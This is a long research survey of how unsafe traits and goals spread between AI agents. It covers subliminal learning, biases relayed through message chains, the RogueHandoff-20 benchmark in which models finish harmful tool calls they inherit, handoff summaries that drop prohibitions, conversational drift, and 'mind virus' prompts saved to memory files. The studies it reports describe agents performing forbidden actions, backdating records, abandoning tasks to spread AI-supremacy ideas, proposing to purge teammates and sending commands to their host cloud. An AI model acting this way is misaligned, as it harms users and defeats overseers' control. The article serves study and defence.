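1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
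2. They discard every output that contains anything except numbers.
3. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favorite animal, and it names cats more often than it did before.

Cloud and colleagues saw this when teacher and student started from the same base model, and generally not otherwise. The instruction about cats slightly alters which numbers the teacher produces. Training the student to reproduce those numbers also shifts it toward cats, because the same weights influence both. In a different model, the numbers and cats would not be connected in the same way. Nief and colleagues cite work that traced the signal to the places where a teacher with the trait and one without it would pick different tokens. Leaving those tokens out of the training eliminated the effect.

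Researchers disagree about how robust this effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on to the weights and leaves the weights themselves fixed. The effect was weak when the add-on was very small or very large, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. After one round of fine-tuning, a Qwen model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with an empty one, compared with 8.9% before fine-tuning. The researchers found no effect in Llama 3.1. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), the standard procedure transferred a bias in only one of four models.

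Other experiments have extended the effect beyond animals and number lists. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a backdoor (a hidden behavior set off by a trigger) and a tendency to hack in an agent task transferred, though again only in particular set-ups. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), animal preferences passed through eight new kinds of training task, but unevenly. On summaries, a preference for whales transferred almost completely and one for giraffes not at all. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), two of five traits passed strongly through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) found transfer even when the student trained only on its own outputs and the scores a judge model gave them.

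Subliminal learning is real but erratic, and it requires changing the student model's weights, which reading a message board doesn't do. It could matter when a company trains a new model on text that earlier agents produced, but it can't explain how agents influence one another during a run.

### Traits passed on by reading

In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect without any training. They built on earlier evidence that a system prompt telling a model to favor a certain number can shift an unrelated preference, such as its favorite animal. They tested all 1,000 three-digit numbers on a small Qwen model to find those that most increased its preference for a chosen animal. For example, 613 was linked to lions.

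They then set up a chain of six instances, each messaging the next. The first had a system prompt to favor the number and a request to spread that preference, and the others had ordinary prompts. After the conversation, they asked every instance for its favorite animal and used only runs in which no instance had mentioned the animal. They repeated the experiment with ten random numbers, which was essential because talk about any number changed the answers.

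For lions, the ten chosen numbers raised the rate in the first instance to about 20 times the rate with random numbers. This ratio fell to 6.3 in the second instance, 5.0 in the third, and about 2 in the last. The effect was statistically clear for nearly all of the ten animals in the first three instances, but for only three animals in the sixth. The bias thus passed through instances that had read only ordinary messages, though it mostly faded along the way.

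The effect on truthfulness was much smaller. In a chain of three instances, the researchers used one set of numbers selected to make the model more accurate on questions about common misconceptions and another selected to make it less accurate. Accuracy differed between the two sets by 1.0 percentage points in the first instance and 0.4 in the third. It was 78.7% with a neutral prompt and between 71% and 74% after a conversation about either set, so the choice of number accounted for little of the drop.

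This is the closest evidence that reading alone can pass on something only a copy of the same model would pick up, but it's weak support for a practical danger. The researchers searched for the most effective numbers and told the first instance to spread them. They expect that other models don't link the same numbers to the same animals, but each chain they report used only one model. The message was also visible, and only its effect was hidden. The note in the disabled-test example, by contrast, contains explicit instructions that any model able to read it could follow.

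### Messages that outsiders could not follow

Similar weights may also help explain why the agents on OpenAI's board understood one another's terse messages, as METR suggested. One agent asked for details of another's research in a single string of mostly capital letters and underscores, full of abbreviations and task names. Agents posted by creating folders in the package store, which may partly explain this style.

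An agent can also understand a message without giving it extra weight. The agents had similar tasks, had run into the same obstacles and used the same package store, which would help any reader make sense of a clipped message. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also reused material from a board written mostly by the internal model, so reuse did not require identical weights. To separate the effects of shared context and shared weights, the investigators would have had to show the same messages to a different model working on the same tasks, and to the same model working on unrelated ones. They could not do this because they lacked access to the internal model.

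## Taking over another agent's unsafe work in progress

Besides reading another agent's messages, an agent can inherit its unfinished work, with the plan made, the files open and the next step chosen. An agent that starts a harmful act has to think of it and decide to do it, but one that takes over partway can carry out the next step without ever considering whether the work should have been started.

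Agents routinely take over work in progress, such as when a session resumes after a crash, a cheap model passes a hard task to a stronger one, or an agent runs out of budget and another picks up its files. Usually the second agent is right to carry on. *Do Not Restart* (2026) proposes a method for such handoffs and gives the example of an agent that must pay an invoice and send the receipt. If the first model has already paid, the second should only send the receipt, because starting over could mean paying twice. The method therefore preserves the first agent's commitments where the evidence supports them and does not reconsider whether they were desirable. A model that is good at such handoffs may also be good at finishing a violation that another agent started.

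### The RogueHandoff-20 benchmark

Wu and colleagues at Tencent's Zhuque Lab built RogueHandoff-20, a set of 20 simulated workplace tasks, to compare starting unsafe work with continuing it. The tasks include issuing refunds, processing medical email and releasing software. In each one, the agent has four main tools. Two are read-only and together show the item awaiting a decision and the fact that rules out the harmful action. The third carries out the harmful action, and the fourth resolves the task safely.

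Each model faced every task in three conditions:

- In the normal condition, it received a legitimate task.
- In the direct condition, a user asked for the harmful action outright.
- In the inherited condition, it received the history of a session in which an agent had been given that same harmful request, had used both reading tools and had issued the harmful call, which had not yet run. The only new message was "Continue".

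The researchers deliberately generated the unsafe histories using a version of Qwen-27B with weakened refusals, and presented each one to the recipient as the recipient's own earlier work.

The simulated service logged every change in a protected record. The researchers scored harm from that record and ignored what the model claimed. A run counted as harmful only if the recipient itself made the harmful call on the exact target after taking over. The first agent's pending call never ran. Dry runs and failed attempts did not count.

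Four model routes (a route is a model reached through a particular provider) accepted a history that ended in an unanswered tool call. The table gives the percentage of the 20 scenarios in which each route did harm, so one scenario equals five percentage points.

| Model route | Normal task | Direct request | Inherited history | Increase over direct request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% | 5 points |
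| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% | 45 points |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% | 35 points |

The last column is more informative than the gap between the first and third columns, though that gap is the most striking. The inherited history contains a harmful request, so a model might do harm because it obeys harmful requests. The direct condition measures that tendency, and any increase above it comes from presenting the same request as work in progress.

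The researchers compared two runs of each of the 20 scenarios, one with a direct request and one with the inherited history. DeepSeek did harm in both runs of eight scenarios and in neither run of three. In the other nine, it did harm only when it inherited the history. Its total therefore rose from 8 scenarios to 17, which is the 45-point difference. If the history made no difference, a changed scenario would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all nine going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)^9, or about 0.4%. For GLM-5.3, all seven changes went toward harm, and the corresponding chance is 1.6%. For GLM-5.3 Flash, seven went toward harm and one away. The chance of a split at least that uneven is 7%, so the evidence is weaker.

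Qwen had the highest rate of harm after inheritance, 95%, and it ran on the same weakened route that had produced the histories. It already did harm in 18 scenarios when simply asked, so its rate could hardly increase. Among the other recipients, the rate after inheritance was 40% to 85%, and the increase was 30 to 45 points. Qwen was also the only recipient that continued a history written by its own model, so the benchmark cannot show whether copies of a model are especially likely to continue one another's work.

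Some providers reject an unanswered tool call, so for two more routes the researchers wrote the call out as ordinary text. Harm rose from 60% to 100% on another DeepSeek V4 Flash route, and from 21% to 53% on a third-party service labeled GPT-5.5. For the GPT-5.5 service, the increase was 27.8 points when counting only the 18 scenarios with complete pairs.

### The last step of the history

To find out how much of the history a recipient needed, the researchers gave GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek only the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the earlier agent's output. A cut could fall in the middle of a sentence, but if it would have fallen inside a tool call, they kept the whole call.

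DeepSeek did no harm at any of the three cuts but did harm in 85% of scenarios when it received the complete history with the pending harmful call. GLM did harm in 5%, 20% and 5% of scenarios at the three cuts and in 40% with the complete history. Harm therefore did not rise steadily with the length of the history. All six of GLM's harmful runs at the partial cuts were among the 22 in which the history ended on a complete tool call, and none were among the 38 in which it broke off in the middle of reasoning or ordinary text. Wu and colleagues conclude that a fully formed action can influence the recipient more than a much longer but unfinished line of reasoning.

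Two details weaken this conclusion. First, DeepSeek never completed a task safely at any partial cut (22 of the 60 runs timed out and the rest ended unresolved), so its zeros do not show that it resisted. Second, the harmful call comes last in every history, so the complete call at a partial cut was usually harmless, such as a request to read a record. For GLM, a clean stopping point with an obvious next step may have mattered more than the presence of a harmful action.

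### Four possible explanations

Wu and colleagues suggest four reasons why a model might finish what it would have refused to start:

- Authorization laundering: the recipient treats the earlier agent's intention as though someone had already approved it.
- Continuation inertia: the recipient takes the next step that fits the history without reopening the original decision.
- Evidence-intent binding: the earlier agent's observations are accurate, and their accuracy makes the wrongful action based on them seem trustworthy too.
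- Structured-action priming: a complete tool call influences the recipient more than a description of the same action in prose.

The researchers consider the cutoff results consistent with the last two. Routes that received the call as plain text also showed large increases, so if priming is responsible, it does not depend on the tool-call format. The plain text still gave the action's exact name and arguments, however.

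The researchers propose, but have not yet run, an ablation experiment that would separate these explanations. It divides the history into the observations, the plan and the pending action. Keeping or removing each part gives eight versions, all ending with the same "Continue". If the pending action alone produced most of the harm, priming would be the likely cause. If harm fell sharply without the observations, evidence-intent binding would be better supported. A version with a harmless pending call in the same format would show whether any unfinished call prompts the recipient to act. Another, with a new message forbidding the action, would show whether a current instruction can stop inherited work.

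### Limits of the benchmark

Each model had only one run per scenario in each condition, so a repeat could change individual results, especially for GLM-5.3 Flash and Qwen.

The low rates on normal tasks are also uncertain because they come from few runs. A model that does harm on 13.9% of such tasks would still get through 20 of them without harm with probability (1 − 0.139)^20, or about 5%, so a result of 0 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 14%. Even that rate is below the 40% to 95% seen after inheritance, so the results support a gap between starting harmful work and continuing it, but they cannot show that starting is rare. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 runs without harm.

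The inherited histories differ from what an agent would normally read from a colleague. One weakened model wrote all 20, and each included a user's request for the harmful act, while in the disabled-test example no user asked for tests to be disabled. Each history also appeared to the recipient as its own work rather than as a note or message from another agent. Any of these differences could change how often a model adopts the behavior.

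The benchmark also did not measure whether recipients passed the behavior on, which the epidemic model in the same paper would require. The researchers did not combine the benchmark with their separate audit of test environments, so no agent in these experiments found and followed another agent's work by itself.

### Other studies of inherited histories

The experiment in *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) involved no harmful request. Models managed a simulated hedge fund with instructions to maximize profit, while messages from stakeholders pressed them to cut emissions. On their own, the recent models all kept to the goal for 30 steps. The researchers then had each one take over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had given in to the pressure. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued as it had. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently held to the goal, and when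 the instructions also required a change of goal partway through a longer run, only GPT-5.1 fully recovered. Several others bought the right stocks with new money but never sold the wrong ones GPT-4o-mini had left them, so the portfolio also carried forward the earlier model's choices.

As in RogueHandoff-20, good behavior from a clean start didn't guarantee good behavior after a takeover. The size of the effect depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, most models recovered from the inherited history, and only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably after a takeover under pressure. The models there were told to put insured patients first, and drifting meant favoring the sickest, so the study measures obedience more than harm. Obedience in a simpler test also didn't predict resistance to an inherited history. Qwen3-235B often followed its standing instructions over a contradictory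 user message, but it was among the models most easily led by the history it inherited.

*History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) tested 17 models on 100 short scenarios in which three harmful steps had already happened, and each model chose among two safe and two unsafe next actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never chose an unsafe action, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did in 76% of scenarios and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 48%. When the instructions gained one sentence requiring consistency with the earlier strategy, the first four models chose an unsafe action in 91% to 98% of scenarios. The sentence had little effect when the three earlier steps were safe, with no model choosing an unsafe action in more than 8% of scenarios.

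With the sentence, some models went beyond the unsafe actions already in the history. In one scenario, a student had been discarding inconvenient survey responses, and an advisor asked for the raw data. Without the sentence, 16 of the 17 models handed over the data, but when it was included, 13 chose an unsafe action, and nine of those backdated a document to make the exclusions look planned.

GPT-5.5 made no unsafe choices after a harmful history in one study, while the service labeled GPT-5.5 did harm in about half the scenarios in the other. The service may have been running a different model. The prompts may also have contributed, since "Continue" may act as a mild version of the consistency sentence, while a list of options that includes reporting the problem makes stopping easy. Rodríguez Salgado recorded choices without carrying them out and switched off step-by-step reasoning where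 possible. Switching off reasoning could matter because models that reasoned first were generally harder to lead astray in the hedge fund experiment. The rates also come from single runs, and under what appears to be the same condition, Opus 4.7 chose unsafely 91% of the time in one part of the study and about 70% in another.

Models may also notice that an inserted history is not their own. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, placed misaligned actions in models' earlier turns, let them continue, and then asked whether they had written those turns. Claude Opus 4.5 denied writing 88% of the histories. The researchers had no naturally misaligned histories by Opus for comparison, so the model may have been disowning bad behavior regardless of who wrote it. In a separate test on ordinary conversations, models asked only to continue almost never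 mentioned that someone had replaced a turn.

In RogueHandoff-20, DeepSeek or GLM might notice that a history written by Qwen looks foreign and be more cautious than they would be with a copy's work. But noticing may have only a small effect on their actions. Wang and colleagues tested harmless preferences, such as a choice between two kinds of video game, and found that an unfamiliar style mainly affected whether models identified inserted text as foreign. Whether the models went back to their usual answer depended more on whether the text contradicted that answer.

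### Summaries that lose a prohibition

Many agents inherit a summary or a plan instead of a full history, and the summary can make a forbidden action look acceptable even if the previous agent did nothing wrong. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* with a chain of three roles. A reviewer correctly found that a task lacked a required approval, a second model wrote a handoff, and an executor acted on the handoff without seeing the full policy. In one illustration, the handoff mentioned the missing approval but called it a formality, and the executor requested the forbidden action.

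When the handoff kept the reviewer's finding intact, executors never chose a forbidden action. When it deferred responsibility for the approval, they chose one 60.8% of the time. Repeated compression weakened or lost the prohibition in 97.2% of handoffs, but led to a forbidden action in only 31.9%. A handoff could therefore be damaged even when the outcome was safe, and it might mislead the next reader.

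The researchers then ran 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged, through two executor models each. Executors chose a forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. Restoring the full description of the missing approval cut this to zero. Telling executors to check for authorization, with the handoffs unchanged, cut it to 1.6%. The starting rate was high partly because the executors' standard policy was to treat the handoff as authoritative and not let a mere caveat stop them. The researchers also chose how the handoffs weakened the approval, so the rates do not measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

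Passing on the complete history would preserve the prohibition, but also the first agent's mistakes. *The Handoff Tax* (2026), which studied the quality and cost of handoffs between coding agents, found that a stronger model did better when it received less of a weaker model's history. When a weaker model took over from a stronger one, removing the stronger model's history made the results worse.

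## Drift and escalation when instances talk to each other

Instances in a conversation exchange many messages, rather than passing work along once as in a handoff, and each reply becomes part of the input for the next. A tendency too slight to notice in one reply can then build up, even if nobody gave any instance a bad instruction.

### How small biases compound

Suppose someone rates each message in a conversation from 0 to 100 for how strongly it favors cutting corners. A simple model of how the ratings change is:

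x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b

Here x(t) is the rating of message t, a is how much of that rating carries over to the next message, and b is the amount the model adds regardless of what it has just read. The rating stays the same from one message to the next at the fixed point, b/(1 − a). Each new message multiplies the distance from that point by a, so the distance shrinks if a is below 1 and grows if a is above 1.

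The table uses two invented cases, both with a fixed point of 20.

| Message | a = 0.8, b = 4, start at 50 | a = 0.8, b = 4, start at 0 | a = 1.2, b = −4, start at 21 | a = 1.2, b = −4, start at 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 21 | 19 |
| 1 | 44 | 4 | 21.2 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 29.8 | 13.4 | 22.5 | 17.5 |
| 10 | 23.2 | 17.9 | 26.2 | 13.8 |
| 20 | 20.3 | 19.8 | 58.3 | 0 (the floor) |

When a is 0.8, both conversations settle near 20 wherever they begin. A single reply to a neutral message would be rated 4 in a test, a fifth of the level that a long conversation reaches. When a is 1.2, the conversations escalate, and a difference of two points at the start sends one toward the ceiling and the other toward the floor.

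Because ratings have limits, even a runaway conversation's rating eventually stops changing. An extreme final rating therefore doesn't prove escalation, since the conversation may have settled at an extreme fixed point. Researchers can tell the two apart by starting several conversations at different ratings and checking whether the gaps between them shrink or grow.

A model can imitate a bad partner without either process. If a partner's instructions keep its messages at 90, a model with a = 0.8 and b = 4 will reply at 0.8 × 90 + 4 = 76 and stay there. Two copies of the model without those instructions would still settle at 20.

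### Fifty retellings of one text

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, had language models pass a text down a line, as players do with a whispered message in the children's game. One instance received a human-written text with an instruction to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it. A fresh instance of the same model then received only that output and the same instruction, and so on for 50 steps. They ran five chains for each combination of six models, three instructions and 20 starting texts, 1,800 in all. Software scored the texts for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length.

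The researchers fitted a straight line predicting a text's score after 50 steps from its starting score. The slope of this line corresponds to *a*, but for all 50 steps together. For every combination of model, instruction and property, the slope implied that scores would converge on a fixed point. Toxicity settled fastest and ended close to zero, so repetition made the texts less toxic.

The pull toward the fixed point was strongest when models could continue a text freely and weakest when they had to rephrase it. If the same holds for agents, those with open-ended tasks will drift more than those with narrow ones. Results after one step also did not reliably predict results after many. Mistral-7B's texts were less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one step but much more toxic after nine.

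The fitted line shows where chains end but reveals little about how they get there. Chains that all escalated to the same extreme would also give a slope near zero, so the toxicity result is reassuring because of where the fixed point lies, not because of the slope. A straight line also fits some results poorly. For both Llama 3 models, positivity split into two clusters, which suggests two fixed points instead of one. The experiment measured properties of prose, and its results may not carry over to what agents do.

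### Two copies of one model left to talk

The best-known case of drift in conversation comes from Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's tests. Anthropic connected two instances and gave them minimal prompts such as "You have complete freedom." In 90% to 100% of conversations, the instances soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence, then to profuse gratitude and spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations dealt with cosmic unity, and many included strings of emoji or blank space. One emoji appeared 2,725 times in a single conversation. Anthropic called this pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state that a process tends toward from many starting points, and said it had not trained the model to behave this way.

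When the instances could end the conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns, before any spiritual material appeared. But the same state turned up in automated safety tests, where the model had a specific task or role. About 13% of those runs reached it within 50 turns. In one, an auditor was trying to elicit dangerous behavior, and Opus 4 drifted away from the harmful task, going from planning a criminal network to reciting single words from Buddhist tradition.

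Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025) compares these conversations to having an image model copy a picture repeatedly until it becomes a caricature. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) summarizes its explanation as small biases amplifying one another, with each instance returning a slightly stronger version of its partner's positive tendencies. That is plausible, but the published figures fit a steady settling into the state about as well. The safety tests are more useful evidence on this point. Some runs that began with quite different tasks still reached the same state, as they would if it attracted conversations from very different starting points, although most runs had not reached it after 50 turns.

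Later models drifted toward different endings. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports on 200 open-ended conversations for each of several models. The bliss state ended 32% of Opus 4.1's conversations but none of those by models from the 4.5 generation onward. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 instead ended up exchanging single emoji, in 66% and 57% of conversations respectively. Mythos Preview mostly stayed coherent, but 55% of its conversations ended in circular talk about being unable to finish. Each model still had a typical ending, so newer training seems to have changed how the conversations end without removing the drift.

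These conversations had no purpose, which may explain much of the drift. Some pairs began by inventing a small task for themselves, but within a few turns that structure was gone. Agents with a real job have something outside the conversation to keep them from drifting.

Ko and Geiping had pairs of instances debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each, with one instance arguing for and the other against. Each of seven models debated both a copy of itself and other models. The researchers converted every reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. When two copies of one model talked, their final replies fell in a region typical of that model, even when neither copy had a side to argue. Claude Haiku 4.5 stood out for commenting on the conversation itself. Anthropic found the same in its open-ended chats, where half of Haiku 4.5's exchanges were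 mainly about the conversation. The two set-ups had little in common, so this habit probably comes from the model and not from the prompts.

Opinions did not become more and more extreme when copies talked to each other. After each turn, every instance answered a questionnaire about its position on a scale from 1 to 5. Without assigned sides, pairs settled at levels that differed by model, with Grok 4.1 on the supportive side and Claude Haiku 4.5 below the midpoint.

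Different models influenced each other unequally. On a scale from 0 (a model's last reply landed where it would have with a copy of itself) to 1 (it reached the partner's usual region), GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.27. Haiku's partners also began commenting more on the conversation itself. But replies also moved far in directions unrelated to the partner's region, so averaging the two models could not predict a mixed conversation. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to soften whichever side they were arguing, while Grok held firm.

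### Games that changed how models described themselves

None of these drifts was clearly harmful. Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, looked for a harmful one, which they call misalignment contagion. Three instances of one model played a game for five rounds. In each round they exchanged messages of under 25 words, and then each chose whether to cooperate with or defect against each of the other two. The researchers used three classic games, with these points for each pair of players:

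| Game | Both cooperate | Both defect | Only one defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 each | 1 each | 5 for the defector, 0 for the other |
| Chicken | 6 each | 0 each | 7 for the defector, 2 for the other |
| Stag hunt | 4 each | 2 each | 3 for the defector, 0 for the other |

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player always earns more by defecting than by cooperating, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In chicken, defecting is better only if the other player gives way. In the stag hunt, cooperating is best, but only for a player who can trust the other to cooperate too. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, players were told that the winner would get a money bonus and the loser would be shut down.

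To measure drift, the researchers had a player answer yes-or-no questions about 12 traits before and after each game, with 1,000 questions available for each trait. A trait's score was the share of answers that matched it. Six traits were pro-social, such as agreeableness and a desire to cooperate with copies of itself. Four were anti-social: Machiavellianism, psychopathy, willingness to manipulate people, and the belief that the ends justify the means. The last two concerned attitudes to risk.

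The measured player had a plain system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that called it a competitive game player and told it to follow the rules. In uniform groups, all three players had this prompt. In mixed groups, one of the other two players was told to value honesty and cooperation, and the other was told to win by any means, including lying. The table shows the average change in the four anti-social scores, in percentage points, calculated from the paper's rounded figures. The last two columns show attempts to prevent the drift in mixed groups.

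| Model | Uniform group | Mixed group | Mixed, system prompt repeated | Mixed, prompt repeated with trait reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +13.5 | +22.8 | +33.5 | −2.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +10.5 | +35.0 | +42.0 | +10.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −7.8 | −6.5 | +8.5 | −15.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +0.3 | +1.8 | +2.5 | +0.8 |

DeepSeek and Llama became more anti-social even when all players had the same plain prompt. Qwen became less anti-social, and gpt-oss-120b's anti-social scores hardly changed while four of its six pro-social scores rose. DeepSeek, Qwen and gpt-oss-120b all expressed more desire to cooperate with copies of themselves after a uniform game than before it. The results clearly support contagion for only two of the four models, though Chang and colleagues present it as a general tendency.

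Copies in the uniform groups drifted in a harmful direction without a partner instructed to behave badly, but this doesn't show that they influenced one another. The game rewarded betrayal, and the researchers had no condition in which a model played against scripted opponents or only read the rules and results. Competition could therefore have pushed each copy in the same direction independently. The reported scores also don't show whether the drift settled or kept escalating, because there were only five rounds and the main results compare only the start with the end.

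In mixed groups the drift was about 9 points larger for DeepSeek and 25 points larger for Llama, which looks like imitation of the malicious player. It could also be retaliation, since a player may answer questions about deception differently after being cheated. In one transcript, a DeepSeek player repeatedly proposed peace in a game of chicken, then threatened to defect with the third player's help after a second betrayal. The mixed groups also changed two players at once, the malicious one and an honest one, though the honest one presumably reduced the drift.

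These experiments with copies of one model provide no evidence of escalation in the strict sense. No one has shown that a small initial difference between two such conversations grows as they continue. In the chain of six instances that passed on an animal preference, the effect mostly faded with distance, as it would if a were below 1. But most of these conversations were short, and many had harmless subjects. Agents that work together for days, as some did on OpenAI's message board, could behave differently.

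### Repeating the instructions and reminding the model of its traits

Chang and colleagues inserted the system prompt again before each of the player's responses, and the drift got worse. Every trait that had moved in an anti-social direction without the repetition still did so, and Qwen's anti-social scores, which had been falling, rose. A common explanation for drift is that a model pays less attention to its system prompt as the conversation grows, but repeating the prompt should then have helped.

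The researchers attribute this to what the prompt leaves out. A model's usual behavior includes implicit traits, such as agreeableness, that no instruction mentions. The wording probably mattered too, because the only trait the prompt named was competitiveness, so repeating it before every reply kept telling the player to compete. The result also counts against fading attention as the main cause of the drift, since repeating the prompt should then have reduced it. A prompt that asked for honesty might have worked better when repeated, but the researchers measured only the player with the plain prompt.

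Their alternative, steering with implicit traits, has three steps:

1. Before the game, the model answers the trait questions with its system prompt in place.
2. The researchers pick out its core traits, those with a score above 85%.
3. During the game, they repeat the system prompt and add randomly chosen statements that express those traits, such as "It is important to treat other people with kindness and respect."

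No anti-social trait passed the 85% threshold, so the reminders were mostly pro-social. This method did better than repeating the prompt alone in 33 of 40 comparisons. DeepSeek's anti-social drift disappeared, and Llama's shrank from 35 points to 10. The method needs no access to a model's weights, so developers could use it with models available only through a company's service.

The reminders had to be frequent to work. DeepSeek's agreement that the ends justify the means rose by 28 points without any intervention, but by only 1 point with a reminder before every response. When the researchers inserted reminders at random, it rose by 14 points with a 50% chance of a reminder each time and by 27 points with a 25% chance. Llama's score on the same trait rose by 32 points even with a 75% chance, about the same as with no intervention.

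The test also favored the method because the reminders came from the same collection of statements that the researchers used to score the traits. A player could do better on the questionnaire by agreeing with what it had just read. This can't be the whole explanation, because scores also improved on anti-social traits that no reminder mentioned. But Chang and colleagues leave open whether the method changes more than surface behavior. They tried it only in mixed groups, so its effect on copies that drift together without a malicious player is unknown.

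## Goals passed on through messages and saved memory

When two instances drift during a conversation, the effect normally ends with the conversation because the next session starts with a fresh context. With saved memory, a goal can carry over into later sessions.

### How saved memory works

In its simplest form, an agent's memory is a text file and a tool for adding to it. When a session starts, the software that runs the agent copies the file into the model's context alongside the user's request. During the session, the agent can call the tool to save information, such as a user's preference or a lesson from a failed attempt. The file remains after the session's context is gone, and the software loads it again next time without the agent having to look for it.

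The next reader of a saved memory file is usually a later session of the same agent, which may by then run on a newer model. If several agents load the same file, one agent's note reaches all of them. Agents on long tasks also write a kind of memory for themselves through compaction. When the context fills up, the model summarizes its progress and continues from the summary.

OpenClaw, a popular program for running autonomous agents, inserts a file about the agent's character and aims into its system prompt. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, copied this arrangement and let agents edit the file, so an agent could change its own standing instructions. They then planted instructions to carry out some action and tell other agents to do the same. Of the agents that adopted these instructions, 88% saved them in that file, and they passed them to the next agent 55% of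 the time. Agents that used an ordinary file did so only 17% of the time, mostly because they never mentioned the instructions after restarting with a fresh context. But the agents chose where to save the text, so those that picked an ordinary file may have been less convinced to begin with.

### Planted ideas in a team of coding agents

Papadopoulos and colleagues use "mind virus" for an idea or goal that spreads because agents that adopt it pass it on. Their first experiment ran six agents for 30 turns each. Five took coding tasks from a queue, shared a workspace, could message one another and kept private memory files. The sixth, the seed, could only send messages, and its system prompt gave it an idea and an urge to spread it.

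Two of the ideas, concern for whales and for the welfare of AI systems, were benign. The misaligned ones were that AI should dominate humans and that one country (China, the United States or Germany) should dominate the world. The researchers had a language model revise the seed's prompt over about nine generations, keeping the versions that spread best. They refined the benign prompts on Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, but the misaligned ones only on Gemini, because they never got one to work on Haiku.

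They also varied who could talk to whom. In one arrangement, the seed could message all five teammates. In the other, it could message only one, and that agent could message the rest.

To score adoption, the researchers warned each agent at the end that its context was about to disappear and gave it one last turn to save what mattered to it. Another model then rated the memory file from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as adoption. An agent that just repeated a story about real whales scored 1. To score 3, it had to take up the cause independently, for example by proposing conservation measures the seed hadn't mentioned. This is a strict test of what an agent chose to save, but it would miss an agent that acted on an idea without recording it.

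The researchers report that when the seed could reach every other agent, the benign ideas spread in all six tested models, though DeepSeek V3.2 didn't write about AI welfare in its memory, which they attribute mainly to limited ability. The idea of AI supremacy spread in DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not in Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Some of that resistance may be because the prompts were refined on a different model, though the researchers had also tried refining them directly on Haiku.

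Adopting a goal sometimes changed what agents did. One team of Haiku agents began writing software to translate whale calls and planned to contact researchers. Gemini agents that adopted AI supremacy abandoned their tasks, wrote manifestos and set up scripts to keep them in place. They often discussed isolating or "purging" teammates that hadn't joined. More serious acts were rare, but in one of 20 trials, an agent sent a command to the cloud service that hosted its sandbox.

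Much of this spread came directly from the seed, which kept messaging everyone. When the seed could reach only one teammate, few others adopted the idea, because that teammate usually didn't pass it on.

### The same ideas over ten meetings

A second experiment tested onward transmission in isolation. Two agents exchanged messages for up to ten turns each and then lost their contexts. If the newcomer had saved enough to its files to preserve the idea, it met new agents in the next round with only those files from the earlier exchange.

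The researchers had to refine the prompts again because the coding team's prompts spread inconsistently. Some of the new ones lasted ten rounds with their content mostly intact. Others spread just as well but lost their original meaning. A call for AI rights became a promise to treat the next mind as real, and a claim about American dominance became a remark about depending on a particular kind of computer. Agents had merged the idea with the helpful character already described in their files and restated it in their own words, usually in a milder form, much as models did in the telephone-game experiment. The versions that stayed most intact included instructions to copy the text word for word, as self-copying attack texts do.

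Idle agents adopted planted instructions more readily than agents with tasks, which often got absorbed in their work and forgot to pass anything on. Describing the meeting as part of a social network also made agents more suspicious. The strongest protection was a short paragraph in the system prompt warning about ideas that try to spread themselves. The researchers tested more than 150 new prompts against Claude Haiku 4.5 with this warning, and none got past the first newcomer. Every successful prompt had openly asked agents to pass it on, which is the behavior the warning described.

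More capable models weren't always more resistant. When the planted text called for an action instead of a belief, GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused even when the text was in its own character file, and it warned the other agent.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also looked for such spread on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Among posts up to March 18, 2026, they found about 2,000 attempts to start it, from about 400 accounts. In the most prominent case, seven accounts posted at regular intervals asking others to repeat an invitation. A few agents did, but there was no sign that the behavior spread from them to others, and the posts died out soon after the seven accounts stopped. Followers of a mock religion kept posting for a little longer, but human interest may explain some of its spread.

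### A goal left for a later session

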